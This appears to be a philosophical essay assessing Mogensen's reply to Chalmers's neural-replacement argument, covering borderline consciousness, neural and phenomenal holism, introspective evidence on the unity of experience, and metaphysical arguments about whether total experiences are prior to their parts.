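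Someone reading down the page can see the pencil marks getting fainter, but Joe notices no change in his experience. Mogensen explains this difference with an idea that goes back to G. E. Moore, that people who try to attend to their experience of a blue sky generally end up attending to the blue of the sky. If it is at least rare or difficult to notice features of an experience other than what it presents, it is unsurprising that Joe doesn't notice that the vehicle of his experience has degraded. He is still right about what his experience presents, and he would be badly out of touch with it only if he were wrong about that.

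This version answers the charge of arbitrariness about as well as epistemicism itself does. If losing a single hair can make a man bald, no special law of nature has to explain why it was that hair, and on the identity view none has to explain why it was that neuron. The remaining worry is that a whole vivid scene disappears when a system crosses the hidden boundary of brain activity, whereas a man who crosses the hidden boundary of baldness loses only one hair. An epistemicist who finds such a large change incredible will have trouble accepting that *E* is identical to *N*.

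### The dispute over borderline consciousness

The supervaluationist version requires borderline cases of consciousness, and many philosophers, including Chalmers, have the intuition that there cannot be any. The epistemicist version may not need them because, as Mogensen notes, an epistemicist can treat "conscious" as a precise term that happens to apply to exactly the same things as a vague one. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon compares being conscious to a light being on. A light can be dim, but if it gives off any light at all, it is on. Similarly, he allows that experience can be more or less intense, but denies that it can be more or less true that someone has any. On Mogensen's account, by contrast, it becomes less true that Joe has experience, even though his experience doesn't become less intense.

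Apart from the appeal to intuition, Simon argues that there are no borderline cases of consciousness. He thinks that whenever something is a borderline case of a word, some description of it would show any sufficiently competent speaker why. For example, if Al is five feet ten inches tall and in a room of average-sized European men, his height shows why he is a borderline case of "tall", whereas merely saying that he is one would not. Simon then appeals to the familiar claim that zombies, physical duplicates of people without any experience, are conceivable. If they are, no purely physical or structural description can show that something is a borderline case of consciousness, because the description leaves open that the thing is definitely a zombie. Descriptions of how things feel don't help either. A person drifting off to sleep may have hazier and hazier experiences, but this is consistent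 with a sharp point at which experience stops.

By this standard, the description "52 per cent neural" doesn't show that Joe is a borderline case, because a speaker could understand it and still wonder whether Joe was simply conscious or simply not.

Michael Antony reached a similar conclusion in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). He set out four conditions we must meet to conceive of borderline cases of something, and argued that we cannot meet some of them for conscious states. We can imagine a row of men with less and less hair to conceive of borderline baldness, but with consciousness there seems to be nothing to vary. Having a point of view already implies being conscious, and varying the amount of neural wiring assumes a theory that the ordinary concept leaves open. Simon thinks that these conditions, as stated, are too weak to support the conclusion,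 and that the stronger ones Antony seems to intend need more defence.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues by elimination that consciousness has borderline cases. The alternatives are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that a sharp line separates the conscious from the non-conscious. He sets the first two aside as extreme. He finds a sharp line hard to believe because almost every scientific theory ties consciousness to something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns. If crossing the line made a dramatic difference, many other things should change along with consciousness, as when water freezes, but the evidence from sleep, anaesthesia and animal life doesn't show this happening everywhere. If nothing else changed, consciousness would hardly matter to anything a creature does.

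Someone could reply that the line between having experience and having none is sharp, but that only a tiny speck of experience appears once it is crossed, much as owning one penny differs from owning nothing. Chalmers seems to allow something close to this when he describes experience fading along the series until it is almost gone. Schwitzgebel doubts that anything as complicated as a brain would produce a single speck. He expects something much richer to fade in, which fits Mogensen's picture of Joe's state as indeterminate between experiencing a full basketball game and experiencing nothing.

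Schwitzgebel says that borderline cases seem inconceivable because people wrongly demand to imagine what a borderline state would be like. There isn't determinately anything it would be like, so whatever they succeed in imagining will be a clear case of experience. He answers Antony and Simon along the same lines. Perhaps we lack a full grasp of borderline consciousness, but people in 1500 lacked a full grasp of what makes something alive, and their word still picked out a real phenomenon that turned out to have blurry edges. He also mentions Hall's different critique of the two arguments, which is based on the logic of vagueness. Mogensen relies on Hall in saying that the arguments face serious difficulties.

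Michael Tye used to defend the vagueness of consciousness, though not in detail, according to Schwitzgebel's *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), Tye instead treats the matter as a paradox, because consciousness must be vague if it is a complex physical property, yet it seems that it can't be vague. His solution is that all matter has a sharp, intrinsic property he calls consciousness*, while it can be indeterminate whether an animal's matter has the right arrangement for the animal to be conscious. So he still allows that some animals may be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. But a biological theorist can't adopt this solution, because if all matter has consciousness* and only the arrangement varies, then Robot, whose silicon has the same functional arrangement as Dave's brain, looks like a conscious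 system.

David Papineau defends another kind of indeterminacy, which Schwitzgebel illustrates with Papineau's example of whale oil. Suppose a community had a word for whale oil before it encountered a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. There may be no fact about whether the old word applied to the new product. Papineau thinks that there may likewise be no fact about whether "conscious" refers to a neural property or to a functional one that always accompanies it in people. But then Robot would also be an indeterminate case, and a biological theorist wants to say that Robot is definitely not conscious. Mogensen's reply requires indeterminacy in the middle of the series but not at the end.

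I find it hard to see Simon's argument moving anyone who identifies experience with brain activity.

Simon's argument should worry a biological theorist less than it might seem to, because it assumes that competent speakers can always, in principle, see why a borderline case is borderline. Someone who identifies experience with a pattern of brain activity already thinks that the ordinary concept of experience reveals very little about what it refers to, so they have no reason to expect it to reveal the boundary. Sharpness would also be a problem for non-biological theories. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argued that if the concept of a conscious state is sharp and correct, then common versions of the identity theory, functionalism and dualism are all false, because they tie consciousness to complex properties. Mogensen adds that assuming sharpness comes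 close to begging the question, since what counts as brain activity is obviously vague.

Still, a defence of borderline cases in general doesn't show that Joe is one. Schwitzgebel's candidates include animals of middling sophistication and human fetuses. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, he also describes an AI system in which information gets only partway into a shared workspace, so that some of the system's other processes can use it and others can't. In all these cases, something about how the system works is partial or undeveloped. Joe works perfectly, and the only thing about him that comes in degrees is what he is made of. That is enough to make him a borderline case only for a theorist who thinks that being made of the right material is part of what an experience is.

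### Replacing the visual neurons first

The order of replacement hasn't mattered so far. Now suppose the surgeons first replace all and only the neurons that encode visual information, and that Joe is the resulting system.

The neurons that encode the shouting, the smell of junk food and the headache are still in place. Anyone who thinks that experience is brain activity will naturally expect Joe to go on hearing, smelling and hurting as before, but to have no visual experience. It may have been unclear whether he had visual experience while the surgeons were working on his visual areas, but it is no longer unclear, because no visual neurons are left. Yet Joe still describes the red and yellow uniforms and believes that he sees them. He would be determinately conscious and rational, but wrong about whether he was seeing anything. Mogensen concedes that Chalmers's argument survives if this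 description of Joe is right.

Mogensen therefore has to deny that Joe has Dave's experience minus the vision. His account already implies this, because it says that no system in the series has any experience other than *E*. That claim seemed harmless when the missing neurons were scattered across the brain, but here it needs a defence, and he uses holism to defend it. His 2024 working paper called the need to assume holism the greatest weakness of his response. The 2025 article omits this remark but still says that a critic can reject holism without begging the question against biological theories. He thinks it is much harder to reject the assumption about vagueness without begging that question.

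### From phenomenal holism to neural holism

The assumption he needs is neural holism. It says that the brain activity encoding one part of an experience, such as the sound of the crowd, produces no experience except as part of an overarching pattern of brain activity that integrates information from many groups of neurons. Mogensen derives it from phenomenal holism, together with two identities that he thinks a biological theorist would naturally accept:

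1. Any part of a total phenomenal state is conscious only because there is a total phenomenal state of which it is part. (This is phenomenal holism.)
2. A total phenomenal state is identical to an overarching pattern of brain activity that binds separate groups of neurons into one coherent representation.
3. The parts of a total phenomenal state are identical to the parts of that pattern which encode particular aspects of the representation.
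4. Therefore, the parts of the pattern are conscious only because there is an overarching pattern of brain activity of which they are part.

The derivation replaces one description with another inside a claim about why something is so. This substitution is safe as long as "because" refers to dependence in the world and not merely to how we explain things. A dualist who accepts phenomenal holism can avoid the conclusion by denying the identities. But this does little to help Chalmers, who is trying to show that the biological theorist's own position leads to something incredible. Since he accepts phenomenal holism himself, he cannot easily object when his opponent relies on it.

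Under neural holism, whether Joe has *E* depends on whether the pattern across his whole system of neurons and chips counts as brain activity. He has all of *E* if it does and none of it if it doesn't. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, then it is indeterminate whether he sees the uniforms, and also whether he hears the crowd or feels the headache.

Suppose that visual neurons make up a fifth of the network, so that Joe is 80 per cent neural when the surgeons finish with vision. He then passes all five cut-offs in the earlier example. The holist reply therefore has the odd consequence that Joe determinately has Dave's entire experience, including the brilliant colours, although chips now do all the visual encoding. A biological theorist who thought that silicon could never support an experience of red will not like this. A holist can accept it, on the grounds that the visual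 part was only ever conscious because the whole was. The cut-offs were invented, and someone might measure brain activity by more than the share of neural tissue. But any measure on which a mostly neural network counts as a brain will give the same result for some small enough part of experience.

### Why the remaining neurons are not a whole of their own

Neural holism implies that Joe's auditory neurons can't produce an experience of sound by themselves, but it doesn't obviously rule out that all his remaining neurons produce one together. These neurons are spread across the brain, and they still combine sound, touch, smell and thought into a coherent picture of a noisy arena. This seems to be an overarching pattern of brain activity that occurs entirely in nerve tissue. If it is a total phenomenal state in its own right, Joe has a determinate experience without vision and doesn't notice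 that vision is missing.

Cortical blindness makes the question pressing. People who have lost their sight through damage to the visual cortex still hear, feel and think, and it would be absurd to say that their consciousness had become doubtful. Mogensen distinguishes their case from Joe's. In a blind person, the neurons for the other senses belong to an overall pattern of brain activity that encodes coherent content without visual information. In Joe, the same kinds of activity belong to an assembly of neurons and chips, and visual information contributes to the content it encodes. It is doubtful whether the network that integrates information in Joe is biological, but there is no such doubt about the blind person's.

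The contrast is real, but it doesn't explain why the larger assembly takes precedence. Joe's remaining neurons belong to that assembly, but they also form a smaller integrated pattern. To deny that the smaller pattern is an experience, Mogensen seems to need a rule, which he doesn't state, that only the largest integrated pattern counts.

Holists need some rule of this sort anyway. Dave's neurons for everything except smell also form a large integrated pattern, and nobody wants to say that his head contains an extra subject who experiences the game without smelling it. The obvious explanation is that this pattern is not a total state because it is part of a larger experience. But this doesn't explain Joe's case, because it is in doubt whether the larger pattern in his head is an experience at all. Mogensen therefore needs the stronger rule that a pattern cannot be a total state if it belongs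 to any larger integrated pattern, even one with too much silicon to be an experience.

The stronger rule has the strange result that connecting silicon chips can end a patient's experience, even though silicon contributes nothing to experience on a biological theory. If the surgeons continue until only the neurons for sound, touch and thought remain, making up 35 per cent of the network, the system has no experience on any of the five cut-offs. Suppose they then unplug the chips and the remaining neurons keep working together, as they might in someone with very extensive brain damage. The remaining pattern is smaller but made wholly of nerve tissue, so by the reasoning about cortical blindness the patient hears and feels again. When the surgeons plug the chips back in, the patient can once more describe the uniforms but no longer experiences anything.

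A defender could point out that the neurons do different things in the two situations. When the chips are connected, the neurons for thought encode thoughts about the colours of the uniforms, so on their own they encode an incomplete scene. This might explain why the smaller pattern isn't coherent enough to be an experience, without any rule about size. But much of what Joe's neurons encode has nothing to do with vision. The headache and the roar of the crowd make sense together whether or not he is also thinking about uniforms, and people often have incomplete experiences.

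The statue raises the same difficulty if Aristotle's admirers instead replace the whole body with gold and leave the head alone. It may be unclear whether the figure still counts as a bronze statue, or clear that it doesn't, but its head is plainly bronze and would be just as bronze without the body. Mogensen needs experiences to differ from statues here, so that no part of an experience counts as conscious independently of the whole, even a part that is large, complex and made entirely of the right material.

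## Introspective evidence: does each part of experience depend on the rest?

Mogensen's argument requires that the parts of an experience depend on the whole. One way to find out whether they do is to attend to one's own experience. People who try this mostly agree that their experiences at a given moment belong together, but they disagree about whether each experience would feel the same if the others changed.

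### One overall experience

In *Motivating the Unity Thesis* (2010), another chapter of his book on the unity of consciousness, Bayne distinguishes the unity judgement from the unity thesis. The unity judgement is a person's introspective judgement that all her present experiences belong to one overall experience. The unity thesis extends this claim to every subject at every moment. Bayne thinks most of the thesis's appeal comes from the judgement, so he asks how far the judgement can support it.

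People are often wrong about how much they experience. In one experiment, more than half of the viewers failed to notice that two cowboys in a picture had swapped heads during an eye movement, although the experimenters had told them to expect such changes. Bayne replies that noticing a change requires comparing the old scene with the new one, not just seeing what has changed. He adds that someone could overestimate how much she experiences and still be right that her experience is unified.

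George Sperling's 1960 experiments raise a more awkward problem. Sperling flashed a grid of about twelve letters and digits for roughly a quarter of a second, and people could report only about four. But when a tone just after the flash indicated which row of four to report, they could name about three of its characters, whichever row it was. Bayne thinks the most plausible explanation is that they saw most of the grid in detail but could report only part of it. In that case, someone might be able to introspect her experience of each of two columns but not both together, so she couldn't check that they belonged to one experience. Bayne still thinks they probably do, because both are available to the same processes of report, and an experience of the two columns would be too large to introspect. This is a reasonable inference about how the mind works, but it goes beyond what she can observe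 in herself.

Susan Hurley raised a different difficulty. Suppose one person has a pain and hears birdsong in a single stream of consciousness, and another has two streams, each containing the same pain and the same birdsong. Both of the second person's streams would seem complete from the inside, so she would have as much reason as the first person to judge that her consciousness was unified. Bayne doubts that one subject can have two identical experiences at the same time. He adds that even if this is possible, it would threaten the unity judgement only if it were widespread in ordinary people, and he sees no good evidence that it is.

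How far one person's judgement generalises depends on how much people vary. Your liking for Vegemite is poor evidence that other people like it, but if something poisons you, it will probably poison them too. Bayne expects the structure of consciousness to vary as little as susceptibility to poison, since it probably depends on deep and stable features of the human mind. He is less confident that experience is unified when nobody is introspecting. Introspection might create the unity that people find, just as opening a refrigerator door switches on the light. Bayne suspects that whatever unifies experience is older and more basic than introspection, but he calls this a hunch. If unity depended on working memory, for example, it might fail in delirium or dreams, when people cannot check. He concludes that the unity thesis deserves a kind of default status, "innocent until proven guilty".

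Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't decide between holism and atomism. Atomists can accept it too, since seeing that a wall is a single wall doesn't show whether its bricks could exist without it. To argue from unity to holism by introspection, a philosopher has to find some sign that the parts of experience depend on the whole.

### Sprigge's painted eye

Sprigge thought he had found one in the way the parts of an experience affect each other's character. In his example, the look of a painted eye in a portrait depends on the mouth, the brow and the rest of the face, and someone who saw that patch of paint alone would experience it somewhat differently. Sprigge held that everything in a person's experience at a moment depends on the rest in this way, including the woman's pain and the birdsong.

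Two philosophers Sprigge admired had similar ideas. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James pointed out that a clap of thunder after silence feels different from an equally loud clap that follows other thunder, because we hear it as breaking the silence. He also thought that no state of mind ever recurs exactly. F. H. Bradley described immediate experience as a felt whole, and held that we distort it when we pick out separate items and try to relate them.

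Sprigge's claim implies that nobody can see the same shade of blue in exactly the same way twice unless everything else in her experience is also the same. Even a faint noise in the next room would change how the blue looks. The painted eye doesn't show anything this general. We see an eye as part of a face, so the face naturally affects how we interpret it, but we don't see a blue wall as part of a noise.

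### Covering a patch, hearing a buzz

In *Stream of Consciousness* (2000), Barry Dainton objected that most of experience isn't as Sprigge says. If you look at an expanse with two patches of different shades and cover one, the other looks just as it did before. If a buzzing sound starts while you are looking at a colour, your overall experience changes, but the colour stays as it was.

Dainton accepts that one part of an experience can affect another. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. But this seems to be a contingent fact about human vision, since we can easily imagine a creature that sees the lines and the fins and isn't fooled. The effect is also local, since the fins change how long the lines look but not how the room smells.

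Sprigge could reply that the buzzing does change the colour, but too slightly for anyone to notice. Introspection can neither rule this out nor support it, which is a serious problem for a claim whose main evidence was supposed to be introspective. Without another argument that the change must occur, Dainton's description of these cases is more believable.

### When sight changes hearing, and hearing sight

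The buzzing example works best if hearing and sight don't affect each other, but experiments on perception show that they often do. These results led Dainton to reconsider the matter in *Phenomenal Holism* (2010).

The best-known example is the McGurk effect. For *Hearing Lips and Seeing Voices* (1976), Harry McGurk and John MacDonald filmed a woman repeating the syllable "ga" and dubbed the film with her voice saying "ba". Of the 54 adults who watched it, 98 per cent reported a syllable that was neither of these, typically "da". They correctly heard "ba" when they listened to the soundtrack alone. When the voice said "ga" and the lips said "ba", a majority reported a combination of the two consonants.

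Later research found the effect much less uniform. Basu Mallick, Magnotti and Beauchamp (2015), in *Variability and Stability in the McGurk Effect*, tested 165 English-speaking adults on 12 recordings. The strongest recording produced the illusion 58 per cent of the time and the weakest 17 per cent. Some people never experienced it, and others did every time.

Sounds can also change what people see. Shams, Kamitani and Shimojo (2000), in *What You See Is What You Hear*, asked eight observers to count the flashes of a white disc on a dark screen. When a single flash came with two or more beeps, the observers typically reported more than one flash. The beeps had to come within about a tenth of a second of the flash.

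These findings undermine the idea that each sense produces its own experience in isolation, so Dainton was right to reconsider. They are much weaker evidence for Sprigge's view. The illusions occur when a sight and a sound seem to come from the same event, such as one person speaking, and nobody has found that watching someone's lips changes how an itch feels. The people who never experience the McGurk effect presumably see the lips and hear the voice in one overall experience, like everyone else, so belonging to one experience can't be enough to make the sight alter the sound.

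The altered experience doesn't seem to depend on the experiences that accompany it, either. Someone who hears "da" because of the film could have heard much the same thing with her eyes shut if the woman had actually said "da". People can also see two flashes in silence if the disc really flashes twice. The experiments show that signals from one sense help to cause experiences in another, but each experience could still be conscious in its own right once it occurs.

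By the end of the 2010 paper, Dainton outlines a weaker kind of interdependence that rests on unity alone and doesn't require any of these effects. There is something it is like for the woman to have her pain together with the birdsong, and she no longer has that combined experience when the birds stop, even if the pain hurts exactly as it did before. This kind of interdependence extends to everything in a total phenomenal state, including the buzzing and the colour. But the pain may still be able to exist without the birdsong, just as a house that is next door to another may be able to stand without it.

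### Gestalt wholes

The case for a stronger dependence comes from the Gestalt tradition, which began in early twentieth-century psychology. Gestalt psychologists such as Max Wertheimer tried to explain our perception of a figure's parts in terms of how we organise the whole. Chudnoff points out in *Intellectual Gestalts* that this is a theory of psychological explanation and could be true even if phenomenal holism were false. He is more interested in the claim, developed by the philosopher Aron Gurwitsch, that some experiences are what they are only as parts of a larger one.

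Chudnoff uses a figure in which three black discs, each with a wedge missing, face one another so that most people see a white triangle lying on top of them. Each disc looks whole but partly hidden, while a disc of the same shape on its own looks like it has a slice cut out. According to Chudnoff, nobody can imagine an experience with the character of the partly hidden disc occurring alone or in a very different whole, and he takes this as evidence that it can't occur in either way.

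Dainton describes two ways a whole might affect its parts. Under strong impingement, a part has a character that could not occur outside a whole of the same or a similar type. Under weak impingement, the whole influences the part, but something with exactly the same character could occur elsewhere. He thinks many supposed examples of strong impingement are really weak. For example, an equilateral triangle can seem to point in any of three directions. In a symmetrical group of triangles, it tends to seem to point along the group's axis, but it can also seem to point that way on its own. Bayne similarly suggests that cutting the white triangle out of the page and laying it on a plain background would produce the same type of experience in a very different setting.

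Chudnoff replies that the two experiences in each pair might represent the same thing in different ways. In the group, the triangle might seem to point along the group's shared axis, whereas alone it might seem to point to three o'clock. The white triangle in the original figure seems to hover above the discs, unlike the one on a plain background.

The reply about hovering is good because it identifies a difference that most people can see. The reply about the solitary triangle establishes less. Chudnoff says only that the experiences could differ in this way, which stops Dainton from claiming a clear counterexample but doesn't show that the impingement is strong. It is also doubtful that the experience of the hidden disc depends on much of the whole. If you lay a white card over the edge of a single disc, the disc will look partly hidden without any other discs in view. Perhaps nothing can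 look hidden unless something seems to be hiding it, but that makes the experience depend only on its immediate surroundings, not on the sounds in the room.

Chudnoff extends the idea to connect sight with thought. His example is a proof that uses dots arranged in a triangle, with one in the first row, two in the second, and so on up to *n*. Two such triangles fit together into a rectangle with sides of *n* and *n* + 1 dots, so the sum of the first *n* whole numbers is half of *n*(*n* + 1). With four rows, each triangle has ten dots and the rectangle has twenty. Chudnoff reports that when he follows the proof, the triangle looks different from an array of dots. It seems meaningful and like a portion of something larger, and he can't imagine a purely visual experience with that character. If he is right, a whole that includes thought can affect the character of its visual parts. But his thesis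 is only that some characters require certain wholes, and a proof is a whole deliberately put together in thought. The example gives no reason to expect the dots to look different when an unrelated part of experience changes, such as when a bird starts singing.

### Gurwitsch's argument about attention

In *Gurwitsch's Phenomenal Holism*, Chudnoff (2012) tries to show that every part of a total phenomenal state depends on the whole. He admits that most of experience isn't like the three discs. If a stray thought occurs to you while you are looking at a house, it would have had the same content alongside other experiences. So he follows Gurwitsch in separating the content of an experience from how it presents that content, and argues that how it does so always depends on the rest of the total state.

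Gurwitsch divided a total state into three regions. The theme is whatever the person is attending to, the thematic field is everything she experiences as relevant to the theme, and the margin contains the rest. In his example, someone thinks that Columbus discovered America in 1492, either while thinking about the great voyages of exploration or while thinking about the growth of Spanish power. The thought has the same content both times, but Gurwitsch holds that it appears in a different light. Chudnoff arranges all of a person's experiences by how central they seem to the theme, with marginal ones least central, and then argues roughly as follows:

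1. An experience has its place in this ordering because of its connections to other experiences.
2. Every experience in a total state has such connections, direct or indirect, to every other.
3. Its place in the ordering helps to determine what the experience is like.
4. An experience could not have had a different character and still been the same experience.
5. Therefore, each experience depends for its existence on its connections to all the others, and so on the total state to which it belongs.

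Chudnoff compares this non-causal dependence to the way a car's being illegally parked depends on its being next to a fire hydrant. The driver's carelessness caused the car to be there, but the car is illegally parked in virtue of being next to the hydrant.

This argument avoids Dainton's objection about the buzzing sound, because the colour can keep its content while its place among the person's experiences changes. But its place may not change. Suppose the woman is attending to the pain in her shoulder and the birdsong is in the margin. When the birds stop, the pain is still her theme, and most of the relations that made it the theme remain. The first two steps show that the pain is connected to everything else she experiences, but not that every connection helps determine its place, which the conclusion requires. Gurwitsch's example doesn't help, since thoughts about Spain are highly relevant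 to thoughts about Columbus.

Even the most ambitious argument from introspection would not show that the whole is more basic than its parts. As Chudnoff acknowledges, the total state might depend on its parts just as much as they depend on it. To show that the whole is the basic experience, one would have to assume that every total state contains some experience that doesn't depend on any other, and he finds no support for this in how experience seems.

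### How this evidence bears on Joe

Even if the gestalt argument shows that every experience has its exact character only as part of a particular whole, a slightly different experience could still occur without that whole. A note can't be the third note of a melody unless two others come before it, but playing it alone would still produce a sound. Mogensen needs the much stronger claim that the neurons Joe has left produce no experience by themselves, not even one in which the crowd sounds a little unlike the crowd Dave hears. Sprigge's holism would make Joe's mistake about his own experience worse, because losing his visual experience would alter everything he heard and felt, yet he would report no change in any of it.

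The same gap protects Mogensen's view from Dainton's argument. The colour looks the same before and after the buzzing starts, but its being conscious could still depend, at each time, on the total phenomenal state it is then part of. Wiese's *Experienced Wholeness* discusses John Searle alongside Wertheimer, Gurwitsch and Chudnoff under the heading of strong phenomenal holism, but the remark of Searle's that Mogensen quotes, which describes experiences as "bumps or forms or features in the unified field of consciousness", is not about their character. A bump in a carpet can't exist without the carpet, but it can keep its shape while the pattern around it changes.

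It is hard to see how introspection could test the idea that an experience must belong to a total state to be conscious. The test would require a conscious experience that belonged to no total state, and introspection couldn't provide one. If someone woke from dreamless sleep to a faint pain and nothing else, the pain would be her total phenomenal state, and holists and atomists would expect her to describe it in the same words.

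## Metaphysical arguments: is the whole experience prior to its parts?

Introspection can't show whether an experience has to belong to a larger whole to be conscious, so holists rely mainly on an argument from explanation. If all the experiences a person has at one time belong to a single overall experience, there should be some reason why. Holists think their view supplies that reason and atomism doesn't.

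### The unity that needs explaining

Bayne and Chalmers looked for a kind of unity that could cover all of a person's experiences without being trivial. The woman in the garden sees redness and a rectangular shape as belonging to the same thing, the book. They call this objectual unity, but it doesn't cover her pain and the birdsong, which don't seem to concern the same object. Spatial unity, in which experiences present things as sharing a space, covers more, since she hears the birds as near the tree. But if she also feels melancholy, her mood may not present anything as having a location. Her experiences are also unified in that they all belong to her, but this is true by definition, so we learn nothing about consciousness from it.

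They settled on subsumption, the relation between an experience and the experiences it includes. Her visual experience of the garden subsumes her experience of the book, and her total phenomenal state subsumes everything she is experiencing. The total state must itself be an experience, not just a list of other experiences. Their unity thesis is that, necessarily, for any set of experiences a subject has at one time, a single experience subsumes them all. In *Phenomenal Unity*, Bayne later treated subsumption as a part-whole relation, so that experiences are unified because they occur as parts of one experience.

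Neither account implies holism, because an experience can include others without being more basic than they are. John Searle described the further choice as one between building blocks and a unified field. On the building-block picture, the brain produces separate conscious experiences of red, of birdsong and of pain, and then combines them. On the unified-field picture, the brain produces one field of consciousness, and whatever a person sees or hears modifies it. Suppose a surgeon could give a dreamless sleeper only the brain activity that normally goes with seeing red. A building-block theorist should expect the sleeper to experience a flash of red, while a unified-field theorist should expect no experience, because the sleeper has no field to modify.

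### The argument from unity

Mogensen cites the explanation of unity as a key argument for holism and credits it to Bayne and Chalmers. It runs roughly as follows:

1. All the experiences a subject has at one time belong to one overall experience.
2. Holism explains this, because it says that experiences are conscious only as parts of such a whole.
3. Atomism doesn't explain it without adding something that binds independent experiences together and never fails to do so.
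4. Therefore, unity is a reason to prefer holism.

If the woman's pain and her hearing of the birds are each conscious independently, atomists seem to have trouble explaining why she couldn't have both without experiencing them together. Any mechanism that joins them could presumably break down, but according to the unity thesis, their unity is necessary.

However, the second step overstates what holism explains. Every ripple depends on some body of water, but two ripples in the same garden can be in different ponds. Similarly, each of a person's experiences could depend on some larger whole even if she had two such wholes at once. According to the unity thesis, she has only one, but holism doesn't explain why.

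Holism doesn't rule out a stray experience unconnected to the rest of a person's experience. If a faint pain can be the whole of someone's experience as she wakes, a stray pain in an otherwise busy mind could count as a second, very small whole. To exclude it, a holist needs a further claim about how large or how well integrated a whole must be. Neural holism requires a pattern of activity that integrates information from many groups of neurons, but that claim about the brain doesn't follow from the whole being prior to its parts.

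Mogensen could point out that he defines a total phenomenal state as one that subsumes every experience the subject has at the time. If an experience can be conscious only as part of such a state, all of a subject's experiences have to occur together. But the view then includes the assumption that each subject has just one whole, which is most of what needed explaining. A holist could also count subjects by their total states, so that two wholes would mean two subjects. But an atomist can count the same way and assign any unconnected experience to a different subject.

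Even a complete explanation of unity wouldn't settle what happens to Joe when surgeons replace his visual neurons first. If he still hears the crowd and feels his headache but sees nothing, his remaining experiences can all belong to one overall experience, just as a blind person's do. His case is then consistent with the unity thesis. Mogensen, who denies that Joe has this reduced experience, needs a reason other than unity.

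### Why Chalmers accepts holism

Mogensen also has a tactical reason to rely on holism, since Chalmers accepts it. Chalmers explained his position in *Strong Necessities and the Mind-Body Problem* (2014), a reply to several critics. One of them, Geoffrey Lee, had used the dispute between holists and atomists to attack Chalmers's general view of necessity.

Chalmers thinks that there are no "strong necessities". It is necessary that water is H2O, although chemists had to discover it. He explains this by how we use the word "water". Reflection alone tells us that if H2O is what underlies the stuff we call water, then water is necessarily H2O. A strong necessity would be a necessary truth that reflection couldn't connect to ordinary facts in this way. The explanation works for "water" because what the word refers to depends on what the world turns out to be like. Chalmers calls an expression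 "super-rigid" if its reference doesn't depend on this, and he thinks that words for experience are plausibly super-rigid. Chalmers summarises Lee's argument in these steps:

1. Either atomism is true, or holism is, or neither the whole experience nor its parts are prior.
2. Whichever of these views is true is necessarily true.
3. Nobody can establish any of them a priori, by reflection alone.
4. All three involve only super-rigid expressions.
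5. A necessary truth that involves only super-rigid expressions and isn't a priori is a strong necessity.
6. Therefore, one of the three views is a strong necessity.

This argument is against combining any of these views with Chalmers's claim that strong necessities don't exist, so it would be just as good if holism were true.

Chalmers responds by rejecting the third step. He suggests that the concept of a total conscious state is more basic than that of a particular experience. We start with the idea of what it is like to be someone at a time, and a particular experience is one aspect of that. If both concepts are super-rigid, and if priority among such concepts mirrors priority among the things they refer to, then total states are prior to particular experiences. He admits that the claim about concepts isn't obvious and that someone could deny the principle connecting concepts to things,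 though he defends that principle elsewhere.

An atomist could reply that we understand what it is like to be the woman in the garden by thinking of everything she is experiencing, in which case the concept of an experience comes first. This seems hard to settle, since people seem able to start from either idea. The argument is also of little use to Mogensen's biological theorist, who doesn't expect the ordinary concept of experience to reveal much about what experience is, and so can't easily infer the structure of brain activity from the order of our concepts.

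Chalmers qualifies his holism because he takes seriously Russellian monism, the view that conscious states ultimately consist of experiential or near-experiential states of microscopic entities. If that view is true, a person's total conscious state can't be absolutely basic, and Chalmers says that if holism requires it to be, he is no longer sure he is a holist. He can still hold that the total state is basic relative to the experiences it includes, such as pain or hearing birdsong. The microscopic states would help to make up the total state, which would give rise to those experiences.

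Chalmers also finds unity much easier to understand on substance dualism, the view that a subject is a fundamental thing distinct from any physical object. Such a subject could guarantee that its experiences are unified. On Russellian monism, it is far from clear why a huge collection of microscopic states should combine into a unified whole. Chalmers divides his confidence between these two theories and says he is more confident of unity if dualism is true.

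These qualifications weaken Mogensen's tactical point. His reply works best for materialists, who identify experience with brain activity. Chalmers can accept holism because he thinks dualism may be true, and still doubt that holism would be true if experience were brain activity. He needs only that doubt to argue that the biological theorist is committed to a Joe who hears without seeing. But Chalmers's relative version of holism is close to what Mogensen needs, because it can be true even if the total state depends on something more basic.

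Chalmers says that if Lee persuaded him that neither holism nor atomism was a priori, he would conclude that both were possible, perhaps for different sorts of experience. Holism might be true of experiences that belong to a fundamental subject and false of others. A materialist who doesn't believe in fundamental subjects would then have reason to expect atomism.

### Rejecting the field without accepting building blocks

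Lee (2014), in *Experiences and their Parts*, addressed holism itself. On the view he calls holistic, awareness forms a single field, and particular experiences are just ways in which that field is modified. They exist only because the whole does. The central reasoning is roughly this:

1. People tend to assume that anyone who rejects the holistic field must accept a building-block view, which may be implausible.
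2. The building-block metaphor suggests several different claims about the parts of an experience.
3. Someone who rejects the holistic field can reject those claims too.
4. Therefore, problems with building blocks don't show that holism is true.

The brick metaphor is misleading if taken literally. Bricks exist before the wall, someone has to put them together, and a builder can remove one without changing its shape. An atomist doesn't have to believe any of this about a pain. The woman's pain might begin at the same moment as her total state, always occur with other experiences, and feel different depending on which experiences accompany it. Even so, neither its existence nor its consciousness would have to depend on the whole.

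This undermines an argument by elimination for any version of holism, but it doesn't show that holism is false. Mogensen says Lee also argues against holism without relying on a localist theory of the brain, and considers even workspace theory compatible with atomism. Cheng (2016), in *Sensory integration and the unity of consciousness*, describes the chapter as mainly a classification of views about the parts of experience and what each view commits its holders to.

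Materialists have a reason of their own to reject the field view as Lee defines it. Suppose that the woman's total state is a pattern of brain activity and that her pain is the part that encodes the sore shoulder. The pattern exists because various groups of neurons are active in certain ways. If the activity encoding the pain also existed because of the pattern, each would depend on the other. Someone could avoid the circle by denying that wholes depend on their parts, but few people deny this about patterns of firing neurons.

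### Whether Mogensen's version is weak enough

In a footnote, Mogensen suggests that his holism is immune to Lee's objections because it is weaker than the usual formulations, but he doesn't develop the point. It is weaker in that it allows the same pain to belong to different total states at different times. This would answer an objection based on experiences surviving change, but not the objection about circularity, because the pain's existence at each moment would still depend on the whole it belonged to then.

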